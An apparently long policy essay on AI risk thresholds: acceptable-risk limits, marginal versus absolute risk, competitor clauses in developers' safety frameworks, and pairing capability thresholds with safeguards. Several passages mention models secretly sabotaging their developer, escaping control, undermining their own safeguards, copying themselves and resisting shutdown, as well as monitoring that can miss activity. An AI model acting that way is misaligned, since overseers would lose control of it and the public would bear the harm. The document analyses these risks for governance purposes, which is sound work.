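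Applied to AI, that ratio would miss many benefits, such as scientific advances that don't add to a developer's revenue. It would also allow a company to cause more deaths among outsiders if it sold more subscriptions. Koessler and colleagues still think cost-benefit analysis may be necessary, because no other industry may offer comparable benefits. They identify three trade-offs that need to be settled in such an analysis.

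The most basic trade-off is between harms and benefits. Larger benefits justify a looser limit, but someone has to decide which benefits count and how to compare, say, a new medicine with a rise in disinformation. Koessler and colleagues think this weighing should happen when the limit is set. A regulator may then refuse to consider benefits when an activity exceeds the limit, because the limit already accounts for them.

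A regulator can account for the cost of reducing risk in two ways. It can loosen the risk limit when safeguards are expensive, or it can keep a firm upper limit and consider costs only below it, as ALARP does. A firm limit seems better suited to catastrophic misuse, because if the limit rose with costs, a developer that had neglected research into cheaper safeguards would be allowed more risk.

Setting a limit also requires deciding whether it is worse to be too strict and block useful models or too loose and let dangerous ones through. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse. The release of a pathogen can't be undone, for example, whereas a company that holds back a model can usually release it a few months later.

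Setting a numerical limit also requires a defined scope, and a narrower scope calls for a lower limit. A twelve-month period fits a company's planning cycle but may exclude harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The limit also needs a rule on causation. A sensible minimum is to count harm that would not have happened without the model, but this includes so many remote effects that a regulator might restrict the limit to direct ones. Where AI adds to an existing danger, the limit should usually apply to the added risk, which requires a baseline for comparison.

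### The case for stating risk directly

Koessler and colleagues give five reasons to set limits on risk, and the most persuasive is that such limits concern what people care about. A common unit also makes different risks comparable. If a company sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately, it may accept a hundred times more risk from one than from the other without anyone choosing to. If it expresses both in expected deaths, it can see the mismatch and shift its safety spending. Koessler and colleagues concede that this requires only risk estimates, not a limit.

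A risk limit attaches a consequence to the risk estimate. A regulator that sets a limit also doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which could soon be out of date, so companies can look for cheaper or better ones.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, partly because developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them. A limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, one might judge how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and others how much it helps with the later steps, up to releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to bias the total towards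 a convenient answer.

Other objections concern responsibility and values. A general-purpose model has countless effects, and its developer can't answer for all of them, so someone has to decide which ones it is responsible for, what a life is worth, and how much weight future generations get. But companies already make these judgements implicitly each time they release a model, so declining to set a limit doesn't avoid them.

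As a compromise, they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. Risk estimates can also inform the decision directly, but only as one consideration among several. For example, an estimate above the risk threshold might oblige the company to notify its board or run further tests. Risk estimates should be given more weight if they become more reliable.

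This approach still requires somebody to guess how much risk goes with a given level of ability, but they can do it once, before the company has a finished model waiting, and outsiders can examine the reasoning. The weak point is Koessler and colleagues' advice that risk thresholds should "inform, but not determine" decisions. They accept that a company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and keep it anyway, because the ability is very useful or the risk estimate looks unreliable. Both reasons can be sound, but a company that simply wanted to ship would give them too.

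### Does the comparison with aircraft and reactors hold?

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI companies, civil society and the EU AI Office to discuss thresholds. According to the OECD's account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, several participants doubted that AI could have limits like those in aviation. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, so past incidents reveal little about the next model, and they are general-purpose, so nobody can list all the ways people will use them.

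Risk is much harder to estimate for a frontier AI model than for an aircraft part. An aircraft manufacturer can estimate the failure rate of a pump from thousands of similar pumps that have run for years. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and the new one may have abilities that the old one lacked. Misuse adds a further difficulty, because people can study a model's safeguards and look for ways around them.

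Others at the meeting replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The history of the aviation figure partly supports them. The British authority set its limit using only an overall accident rate and two rough assumptions, although showing that a particular design meets the limit takes far more data. The lack of failure statistics is therefore little reason to avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable, but it is a strong reason not to treat a developer's estimate as proof that its model complies.

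When a hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation may focus mainly on the hazard, meaning what could go wrong and how badly, and less on the calculated risk. Capability thresholds for AI similarly put more weight on the hazard than on calculated risk.

Participants also warned against holding every type of risk to the same standard when the evidence differs so much. Cybercrime has a long record, whereas risks from models acting autonomously are newer. They also pointed out that any threshold contains a value judgement about how much risk to accept, which a precise-looking probability such as "one in a million" can hide.

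### What risk models can estimate

Since the summit, researchers have tried to quantify some of these risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), one of the more detailed attempts, begins with a set of attack scenarios and models the risk from each without AI. It then models the same scenarios with AI, using its performance on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as an indicator of what attackers could do.

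A benchmark score doesn't directly show how many more attacks will succeed, so estimators have to translate it into changes in the number of attacks, their effectiveness and the targets. The study compares human estimators with language models. Using language models would make it much faster to update the figures when a new model needs assessing. The estimates go into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which, for instance, the chance of stealing data depends on the chance of having broken in. Sampling from the network many times gives a range of possible harm instead of a single figure.

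Such a model can estimate the proportional increase in expected harm from AI, show which stages of an attack AI helps most, and identify the assumptions that contribute most to the uncertainty. The last of these is probably the most useful today, because if most of the uncertainty comes from one factor, such as how many attackers would try, the developer knows to study that factor next.

The method is much less able to show that a model's total risk lies below a limit such as 5 in 1,000,000 a year. It covers only the scenarios somebody thought to include. Its inputs rest heavily on judgement, and even when estimates from human experts and language models agree, they may share a mistaken assumption. A proportional increase also has to be multiplied by a baseline before it can be compared with an absolute limit. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far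 worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Cybercrime has a baseline, but there is hardly any history from which to estimate one for a model escaping its developer's control.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper on the general approach, cites earlier work on probabilistic risk analysis and on expert judgement about critical infrastructure, which have both long dealt with rare events. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus on the subject. For now, quantitative risk models are a reasonable basis for comparing scenarios and safeguards, but a poor one for certifying an AI model as safe enough.

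### Severity without probability

Poor estimates may not fully explain why companies don't publish numerical limits, since some companies do quantify one half of the criterion, the severity of harm. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't state what probability of it OpenAI would accept.

Stelling and colleagues rated twelve frameworks on how well they defined a risk tolerance, and every company scored below 25%. The thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

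Severity alone can't decide whether a risk is acceptable, because likelihood matters too. A developer's best estimate might be that one model has a one-in-50 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills more than 50 people, and that another has a one-in-50-million chance. Both could contribute to severe harm as the developer defines it, but hardly anyone would treat them alike.

Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a model could cause large-scale harm and rarely how likely that harm was. When a threshold leaves out the probability, people can assume whichever one gives the outcome they want. One person can argue that any possibility of severe harm is too much, which would rule out nearly every useful model, while another can argue that the harm has to be likely, which would permit a 40% chance of a massacre.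 Koessler and colleagues warn that the omission can make thresholds too strict, so it doesn't always favour the company.

Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit risk tolerance gives outsiders a reference point for noticing when a company weakens its standards. A company that states only the severity of the harm it wants to avoid could go from accepting a 1 in 100,000 chance of that harm to accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance without changing a word of its framework.

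### Dividing up an accepted risk: an illustration

The following example shows what a complete criterion would involve, using illustrative figures that no government or company has adopted. Suppose society accepts an added probability of 1 in 10,000 per year that frontier AI causes an event killing 1,000 people, which is 0.1 expected deaths a year. Five developers share this allowance equally, and each divides its part equally among four types of risk: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each of the 20 shares is then a probability of 1 in 200,000 per year.

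The division is the same kind of arithmetic the British authority used for Concorde, and its result depends just as much on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly limit for one developer and one type of risk |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 in 1,000,000 |
| Ten developers instead of five | 2.5 in 1,000,000 |
| Half of the total goes to one type of risk | 10 in 1,000,000 for that type, about 3.3 for each of the others |
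| Society keeps half in reserve for risks that nobody has listed | 2.5 in 1,000,000 |
| The 1 in 10,000 covers ten years instead of one | 0.5 in 1,000,000 |
| The event kills 10,000, with the same expected deaths | 0.5 in 1,000,000 |
| The event kills 10,000, and the limit falls with the square of the toll, as in the Dutch rule | 0.05 in 1,000,000 |

The starting figure matters most, and 1 in 10,000 is lenient. The British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat that probability of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. Each developer's total in the example is 20 in 1,000,000, which is twice ONR's upper level for a nuclear site, and that level covers accidents that kill as few as 100 people. But the individual risk from the starting figure is only about 1 in 80 billion a year (0.1 expected deaths spread over 8 billion people), far below the one in a million that many regulators accept. People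 will therefore prefer to quote individual risk if they want a looser limit and societal risk if they want a stricter one.

Equal shares are simple but not obviously fair, because a company with a billion users gets the same allowance as one with a thousand. If a sixth developer enters the market, everyone's share falls from 5 to about 4.2 in 1,000,000, so a model that met its limit last year could fail this year without having changed. A regulator could reserve some of the total for newcomers, but existing developers would then face a stricter limit from the start. Each developer's share also has to cover every model it offers, so a developer with three equally risky models would have less than 2 in 1,000,000 for each.

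Developers could also pool their four shares. American launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast from rockets. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same and simplified licensing. A developer with a pooled limit could accept more cyber risk if it had almost eliminated biological risk. But it would have to add the two risks together, which developers rarely attempt.

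Adding up developers' separate estimates can also understate the total risk. If an attacker uses one company's model to plan an attack and another's to write the code, each developer may correctly report that its own model would not have been enough. Neither estimate then includes the combined risk, so the total can be above 1 in 10,000 even when all 20 shares are within their limits.

Finally, someone has to decide which estimate to compare with the limit. Suppose a developer's risk team puts the yearly probability between 0.1 and 10 in a million, with a best guess of 1 in a million. If the limit is 5 in a million, the best guess is within it, but the upper end is twice the limit. ONR generally compares best estimates with its figures, because the framework behind them drew on actual industrial data. A developer without such data has a weaker case for using its best guess. If it used the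 upper end instead, it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back.

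## Choosing what the risk is compared with

A developer can estimate a model's absolute risk or its marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, and marginal risk is the difference between that total and a baseline the developer has to choose. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 100 in 1,000,000 a year and that a new model would raise it to 103. The absolute risk is 103 in 1,000,000, and the marginal risk is 3 in 1,000,000 compared with a world without the model. If the baseline instead includes a competitor's equally capable model that has already raised the chance to 103, the developer might argue that its own model adds no risk.

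### The baselines in use

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe several baselines:

- The world without the model, or without modern AI at all. A developer might ask how much more a novice can do with the model than with textbooks and a search engine.
- Human experts. The developer gives people and the model the same task and compares the results.
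- The developer's previous model.
- A competitor's model.

The natural baseline for measuring how much harm a model causes is a world without the model. For misuse, researchers can estimate the risk in that world from statistics, incident reports and case studies of past attacks, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does. For loss of control, the baseline is effectively zero because a world without AI models has none that could escape, so marginal and absolute risk are the same.

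A comparison with experts measures ability more than risk. A model that is only as good as a virologist may still be dangerous, since most terrorists can't hire one. The result also depends on who the experts were and how hard they tried. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines must be more rigorous and transparent for comparisons with them to be meaningful.

Comparing a system with its predecessor is often the most practical option. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI but can't check how often either one is right, because the outcomes arrive late, are unknowable or cost too much to collect. Judging which of the two is worse can be easier than measuring either. The weakness of this comparison is that people may consider the old process safe only because they are used to it.

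A developer can also compare two ways of releasing the same model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) discusses comparing an open release, where anyone can download the model, with access through the developer's own servers. This comparison requires the developer to examine how well its restrictions work instead of assuming that a restricted release is safe.

For total risk, the most important choice is whether the baseline includes other companies' AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses "pre-AI" for a baseline without modern AI systems and "post-AI" for one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers are inconsistent in their policies about which baseline they mean. A pre-AI baseline can stay fixed for years, whereas a post-AI baseline rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous model.

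### What the competitor clauses allow

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The requirement to be more protective is very easy to meet if the other developer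 has almost no safeguards.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers competitors when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. It takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. This part of the framework doesn't repeat the formal clause's requirements to confirm the facts rigorously and tell the public, so OpenAI could give some weight to a competitor's weak safeguards without using that clause.

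OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework in September 2026. Its governance framework of May 2026 says that the company will keep using the earlier framework alongside the new one. OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations in the rewrite it announced in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing framework to classify Astra as the company's first model with Critical cyber abilities. The clause on competitors covers Critical models, so it could now affect a model that OpenAI already has.

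Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, had a looser clause. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, so the competing model didn't have to exist yet. It reasoned that the added risk from Anthropic "would be small". If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate, but it did not promise to stay safer than the competitor. The first version, in 2023, had reserved such a step for an "extreme emergency" and required consultation with the authorities. Version 3, a comprehensive rewrite, replaced version 2.2 in February 2026 and dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

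Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) has a narrower clause about security against model theft. The company may adjust its recommended security level if a model's abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. An earlier version said more broadly that Google DeepMind's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 removed that line but kept the observation that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry uses them.

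Meta's February 2025 framework builds the comparison into the threshold. A model reaches the "critical" level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". On a literal reading, if two companies offer models that can each help a terrorist make the same weapon, neither model is critical, because the terrorist could use the other one. The stricter safeguards would then never apply, so Meta would not need to lower them. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta uses the test in practice.

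OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, who said that competitive pressure, not safety, governs its decisions. That claim doesn't entirely fit OpenAI's report in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI made that decision voluntarily and can still use the clause for another model.

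### Why marginal risk appeals to developers

A developer controls only its own models. If anyone can already download a model that helps with a certain attack, another developer does little to protect the victims by withholding a similar one. It still bears the cost of withholding the model, and it may lose customers to a less careful company. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they are concerned about using competitors as the baseline.

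*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that anyone can download. Those that exceed the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while those well below that level would get simpler evaluation and self-governance. This saves effort where extra checks would achieve little. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model that needs only light checks this year may be more capable than one that needed an audit two years ago. According to the framework, a comparison at release also doesn't establish how much harm could follow.

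The argument is strongest when nobody can remove the existing danger. A company can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, though it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU Code of Practice appears to let developers compare their models with open ones when setting security measures, but is less clear about whether they can do so for other safeguards. The distinction makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free.

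### Where the argument breaks down

For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the claim that weaker safeguards would add no risk when a competitor's model is already poorly protected: attackers know about that model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They call the first two questionable and the last unlikely. An attacker may simply use the best-known chatbot, so its safeguards can matter even if an obscure competitor has none.

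The argument applies less well to accidents, because they tend to increase with the number of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000, a second chatbot with the same fault and as many new users doubles the number of people at risk. Loss of control is similar, because each additional model could also escape.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes this point with laboratories that modify viruses. One laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If a second laboratory is equally careless, the monthly chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic is 1.99%. The second laboratory's marginal risk, correctly calculated, is therefore 0.99%, which is almost as high as its absolute risk and hardly excuses its carelessness.

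When a developer counts only the risk it adds to what others already create, its share of the total looks smaller as the danger grows. In the discussion of the post, one participant suggests that a developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total, since there are only three to ten frontier developers. A reply gives a counterexample with three developers, each with an independent 80% risk of causing disaster. Two such developers would create a 96% chance of disaster, and three would create a 99.2% chance. The third therefore adds only 3.2 percentage points, about 31 times less than the total. Each of the three can make the same calculation about itself, and if they all accept the extra 3.2 points and proceed, the chance of disaster is 99.2%.

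Some legal systems already reject this kind of reasoning. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine, yet some courts would hold all five operators liable.

A developer that wants to use a competitor clause also has to establish that the competitor's model has passed the threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would make no meaningful difference. Companies find it hard to tell whether even their own models have passed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, it was still working out whether the model needed them. Competitors may also keep some safeguards secret, so outsiders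 can easily underestimate them. A company under pressure to release has a reason to overestimate the other model's abilities too, and both errors make it easier to justify weaker safeguards.

### The rule for trains

These clauses resemble a principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A regulator can apply it without deciding from first principles how many deaths are acceptable. If the present railway kills two passengers per billion journeys (an invented figure), the new one must not exceed that rate.

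This works because the baseline is stable. The existing railway has years of accident records, and the public already tolerates its risk. If the new railway turns out safer, it can become the standard for the next one, so the permitted risk stays level or falls. That would not hold if an operator could choose the most dangerous railway in service as its baseline. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more people.

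AI developers have no agreed baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues warn that when baselines keep shifting, absolute risk can rise undetected across the industry. Trains also differ from AI models in that a new train often replaces an old one, so passengers face the risk of one or the other, while a new AI model usually joins its competitors on the market. Even if every new model were as safe as the last, ten could carry more total risk than one.

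### Five releases, each slightly riskier

Suppose a developer's models carry a biological risk of 4 in 1,000,000 a year. The developer allows each new model to carry up to 10% more risk than the one it replaces, and every new model carries the full 10%. The table also shows whether the same releases would meet a limit of 10% above the starting level and a ceiling of 5 in 1,000,000, which was the limit in the earlier illustration of how society might divide up an accepted risk.

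| Release | Yearly risk per 1,000,000 | Rise since the start | At most 10% above the previous model | At most 10% above the start | At most 5 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.40 | 10% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 4.84 | 21% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Third | 5.32 | 33% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Fourth | 5.86 | 46% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Fifth | 6.44 | 61% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

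The increases compound, because each one applies to a level that earlier releases have raised. Five increases of 10% multiply the risk by 1.1⁵, or about 1.61. By the eighth release the risk has more than doubled, even though every release passes the developer's own test.

Nobody would probably notice a single 10% rise, because estimates of these risks can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The developer could sincerely report each time that the new model did not "meaningfully" increase the risk.

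The same thing can happen when five companies take turns releasing models, each using the most dangerous model on the market as its baseline. Each company then accounts for only its own increase in risk, and none is responsible for adding up the increases. Risk can also rise suddenly, because one company dropping its safeguards can give all the others a reason to lower theirs at once.

### Ways to keep the baseline from drifting

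One remedy is to fix the date of the baseline, as OpenAI partly does. Its High threshold for biological and chemical risk compares a model's help to a novice with the tools available in 2021, and its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research uses its researchers' productivity in 2024. In the table, a fixed baseline stops the second release.

A fixed baseline date becomes less informative as the world changes, though. By 2030 even a weak model may look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, although withholding it would protect nobody. Testers may also struggle to find volunteers who still work without AI, as people did in 2021. If defences have improved since then, the comparison also overstates the danger. Developers could address some of these problems by publishing two risk figures, one relative to the fixed date and one relative to the models now available.

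A fixed date still doesn't limit total risk if the developer tests each model alone. Five models that each add 10% to the 2021 level would all pass, but together they could add 50%. OpenAI's fixed dates also apply only to how it classifies a model. A competitor's release can still lead OpenAI to require weaker safeguards for a model in the High category, even though the model stays in that category.

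An absolute ceiling alongside the marginal test would deal with accumulation more directly. In the table, the ceiling stops the third release, however small the increase in risk. But a ceiling requires an estimate of absolute risk, which developers hoped to avoid by using marginal risk. A ceiling on the whole industry's risk can also be unfair. If careless companies have already used it up, a careful one would have to withhold a model that adds almost no risk, while the others keep selling theirs. Giving each developer its own share would fix this, but a company acting alone can't make its competitors stay within their shares.

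Developers could also announce when they use a competitor clause, as OpenAI has promised to do. Outsiders could then check the reasoning and count how often developers use the clause. But attackers might learn from the announcement which competitor's model is poorly protected, and other companies might treat it as permission to lower their own safeguards. Developers could reduce the first problem by announcing only that they used the clause and giving the details to a regulator.

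Companies may be reluctant, for legal reasons, to announce that they have lowered a safeguard. The announcement would record that they recognised a risk, protected people against it and then weakened the protection, which Williams and colleagues think could strengthen a claim for damages. A promise of public notice also has no effect under a test like Meta's, because Meta does not lower a safeguard when a competitor's model keeps Meta's model below the critical threshold.

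## Turning an accepted level of risk into capability thresholds and safeguards

Developers measure capability in place of risk because no experiment can show whether a model adds 3 or 30 in 1,000,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Testers can find out whether the model spots a beginner's mistakes in a laboratory protocol, or how many stages of a simulated break-in it completes. They can do this before release, whereas the harm might appear years later. A risk limit and a baseline don't specify what to test for, so somebody has to work out which tests to use and which result corresponds to the limit.

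The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise between limits on risk and limits on computing power, but they only work if someone has connected the capability to the risk. The sports club's rule of 75-millimetre shells at 100 metres protects people because of how far such shells throw debris. The same distance would protect the crowd less if the club used 150-millimetre shells. A capability threshold that a company has copied from a competitor, or picked because it sounds alarming, has the same weakness.

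### From a harm to a threshold

A derivation that would justify a threshold has six parts. Take a criminal group that wants to shut down a region's hospitals for ransom:

1. The harm scenario specifies the attacker, the target and the severity. Here, ten criminals disable the hospitals' computers for a week and patients die.
2. The steps to harm are everything the group has to get right, such as getting into the network, spreading through it unnoticed and destroying the backups.
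3. The model's contribution is how much likelier each step becomes, compared with the chosen baseline. A group that can buy stolen passwords gains little from help with getting in, but it may gain a lot from help with staying hidden.
4. The capability level is the test result at which these contributions would use up the accepted risk, given the safeguards.
5. The required safeguard is a protection with a stated performance, for example one that stops nine in ten such groups from getting useful help.
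6. The residual risk, with the safeguard performing that well, has to be within the limit. If it isn't, the developer strengthens the safeguard or lowers the capability level and does the sum again.

Developers call the work on the first few parts threat modelling. Analysts can start with a catastrophe and ask how a model might enable it, or start with an ability and ask how people might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) recommends doing both. Analysts draw on forecasts, expert surveys, tabletop exercises and the history of similar technologies.

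OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) gives part of the reasoning that links an accepted level of risk to thresholds and safeguards. For its lower biological threshold, it describes a scenario in which non-state terrorists use known biological or chemical agents, and the model contributes by giving "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic technical training. The safeguards for this threshold are security controls and protection against misuse. The table of thresholds doesn't break the attack into steps, estimate how much likelier it becomes, or give a figure for the remaining risk.

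OpenAI may have done this work internally, since it keeps a threat model for each area and its Safety Advisory Group approves them. It also has a good reason not to publish everything, because a list of the steps at which novices usually fail would help them. That justifies withholding the middle of the derivation, but a company could still publish the accepted risk it starts from and the residual risk it estimates at the end.

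Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a full chain for one threat, a model that secretly works against its developer. It argues from a threat model through eight claims to an overall assessment. It claims that severe hidden misalignment of the most pervasive kind is "very unlikely", and that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Combining these claims requires numbers. The remaining chance of catastrophe is 0.4% if the two phrases mean 1% and 60%, but 20 times lower, at 0.02%, if they mean 0.1% and 80%.

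### Pairing each threshold with a safeguard

Campos and colleagues, who adapt risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, propose two linked indicators. As Stelling and colleagues summarise them, a key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works. When a model reaches a set value on the first, the developer must reach a set value on the second. If it can't, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

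For example, the risk indicator might be the number of stages a model completes in a ten-stage simulated attack, with a threshold of five. The control indicator might be the share of skilled attackers that the safeguards stop, with a threshold of 90%. If the model completes six stages and the safeguards stop only 70% of attackers, the developer delays deployment. Testers can measure both values, and an outsider who sees the results can check whether the developer followed its rule.

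The developer still has to justify the pair by using a risk model to show that 90% is enough at five stages. It also has to specify what the 90% measures. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests may stop far fewer than 90% of attackers, because attackers can try again, especially once somebody posts a working method online. If each try has an independent 10% chance of getting through, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten tries will succeed.

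One control indicator is rarely enough. Campos and colleagues distinguish containment measures, which prevent the model from being stolen or escaping, from deployment measures such as filters and usage monitoring. A thief who copies the model can run it without the filters, so a filter that stops 90% of attackers on the company's own service stops none on a stolen copy. Their third category, assurance processes, provides positive evidence of safety where the other two are not enough.

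Anthropic's early policies, with their AI Safety Levels and promise to pause, had roughly this if-then structure, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026), Anthropic instead writes that it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. It recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. This resembles a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

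A developer can base a safety case on the model it has built, which isn't possible for a control indicator written two years earlier. But the developer also decides what counts as a strong argument when it already has a model to release. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, writing that one developer's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

Some controls are already specific enough to measure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that should produce an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. These time limits would make a good control indicator for speed, but they don't cover activity that the monitors miss. OpenAI would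 need a second indicator for that, such as the share of staged attacks that the monitors catch.

### How developers say they choose

The Frontier Model Forum describes thresholds that work in pairs. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the developer applies an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to proceed. The Forum says this avoids both spending on safeguards too early and adding them too late.

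The second threshold is looser than a key control indicator. It is a judgement based on the model's abilities, how well its safeguards are expected to work and how resilient society is. Amazon, for example, considers whether its safeguards prevent "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors", but does not say what failure rate would count as unreliable.

Developers also have to choose which risks get thresholds at all. The Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable:

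- The model creates more risk than existing tools such as search engines do.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, for example tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible route to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could be immediate or irreversible.

OpenAI's criteria are similar, but they also require that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. This condition is understandable, since a threshold that nobody can test is hard to enforce, but it means that a grave risk can go without a threshold because the tests are poor. The April 2025 framework listed a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, and its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, as "Research Categories". OpenAI listed possible responses to these abilities but did not set High and Critical levels for them.

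The Forum acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Developers' estimates are mostly qualitative, and any numbers in them often come from consulting experts. Neither of the Forum's two reports includes a worked example that starts with a harm of, say, $30 billion and derives a capability level from it. The Forum explains well why companies use this type of threshold, but it says little about why a company sets one at a particular level.

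### The tiers compared

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two tiers: a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented new ones. The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon reflect their frameworks as of the first half of 2025. Google DeepMind has since published version 3.0.

| Framework | What the tier covers | How the developer measures it | What it triggers | Any number? |
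|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (version 2, April 2025) | Helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons; automating cyberattacks on reasonably protected targets; speeding up AI research | Capability tests; the baseline is 2021 tools for biology and 2024 productivity for AI research | Security controls; for biology and cyber, also safeguards against misuse before external release | No |
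| OpenAI, Critical (same version) | Enabling new kinds of biological weapon; attacking well-defended systems without human help; fully automated AI research | Capability tests; for AI research, also the speed of progress | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | AI progress at five times its 2024 speed |
| Anthropic, weapons (version 3.4, July 2026) | Helping people with basic training make known weapons; replacing the rare experts needed for new ones | No fixed tests | At least its existing "ASL-3" protections, over a wider range of uses for new weapons | New weapons: harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse |
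| Anthropic, misaligned systems (same version) | Models with enough access and autonomy for disastrous sabotage to be plausible | No fixed tests | Published reports on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | No |
| Anthropic, automated research (same version) | Replacing all its researchers, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Cost of replacing staff; comparison with past rates of progress | Security research, comprehensive logs, alignment checks, outside review | Cost within a factor of five, or double the rate of progress |
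| Google DeepMind (version 2.0, 2025) | "Critical Capability Levels", such as making serious cyberattacks much cheaper | Tests with an alert set below the critical level | Closer assessment and stronger safeguards | For one cyber level, attackers' costs cut to a tenth |
| Meta (February 2025) | Moderate, High or Critical, by how far a model enables a catastrophic scenario | Assessment in the planned form of release, from closed to fully downloadable | Release, no release, or a halt to development | No |
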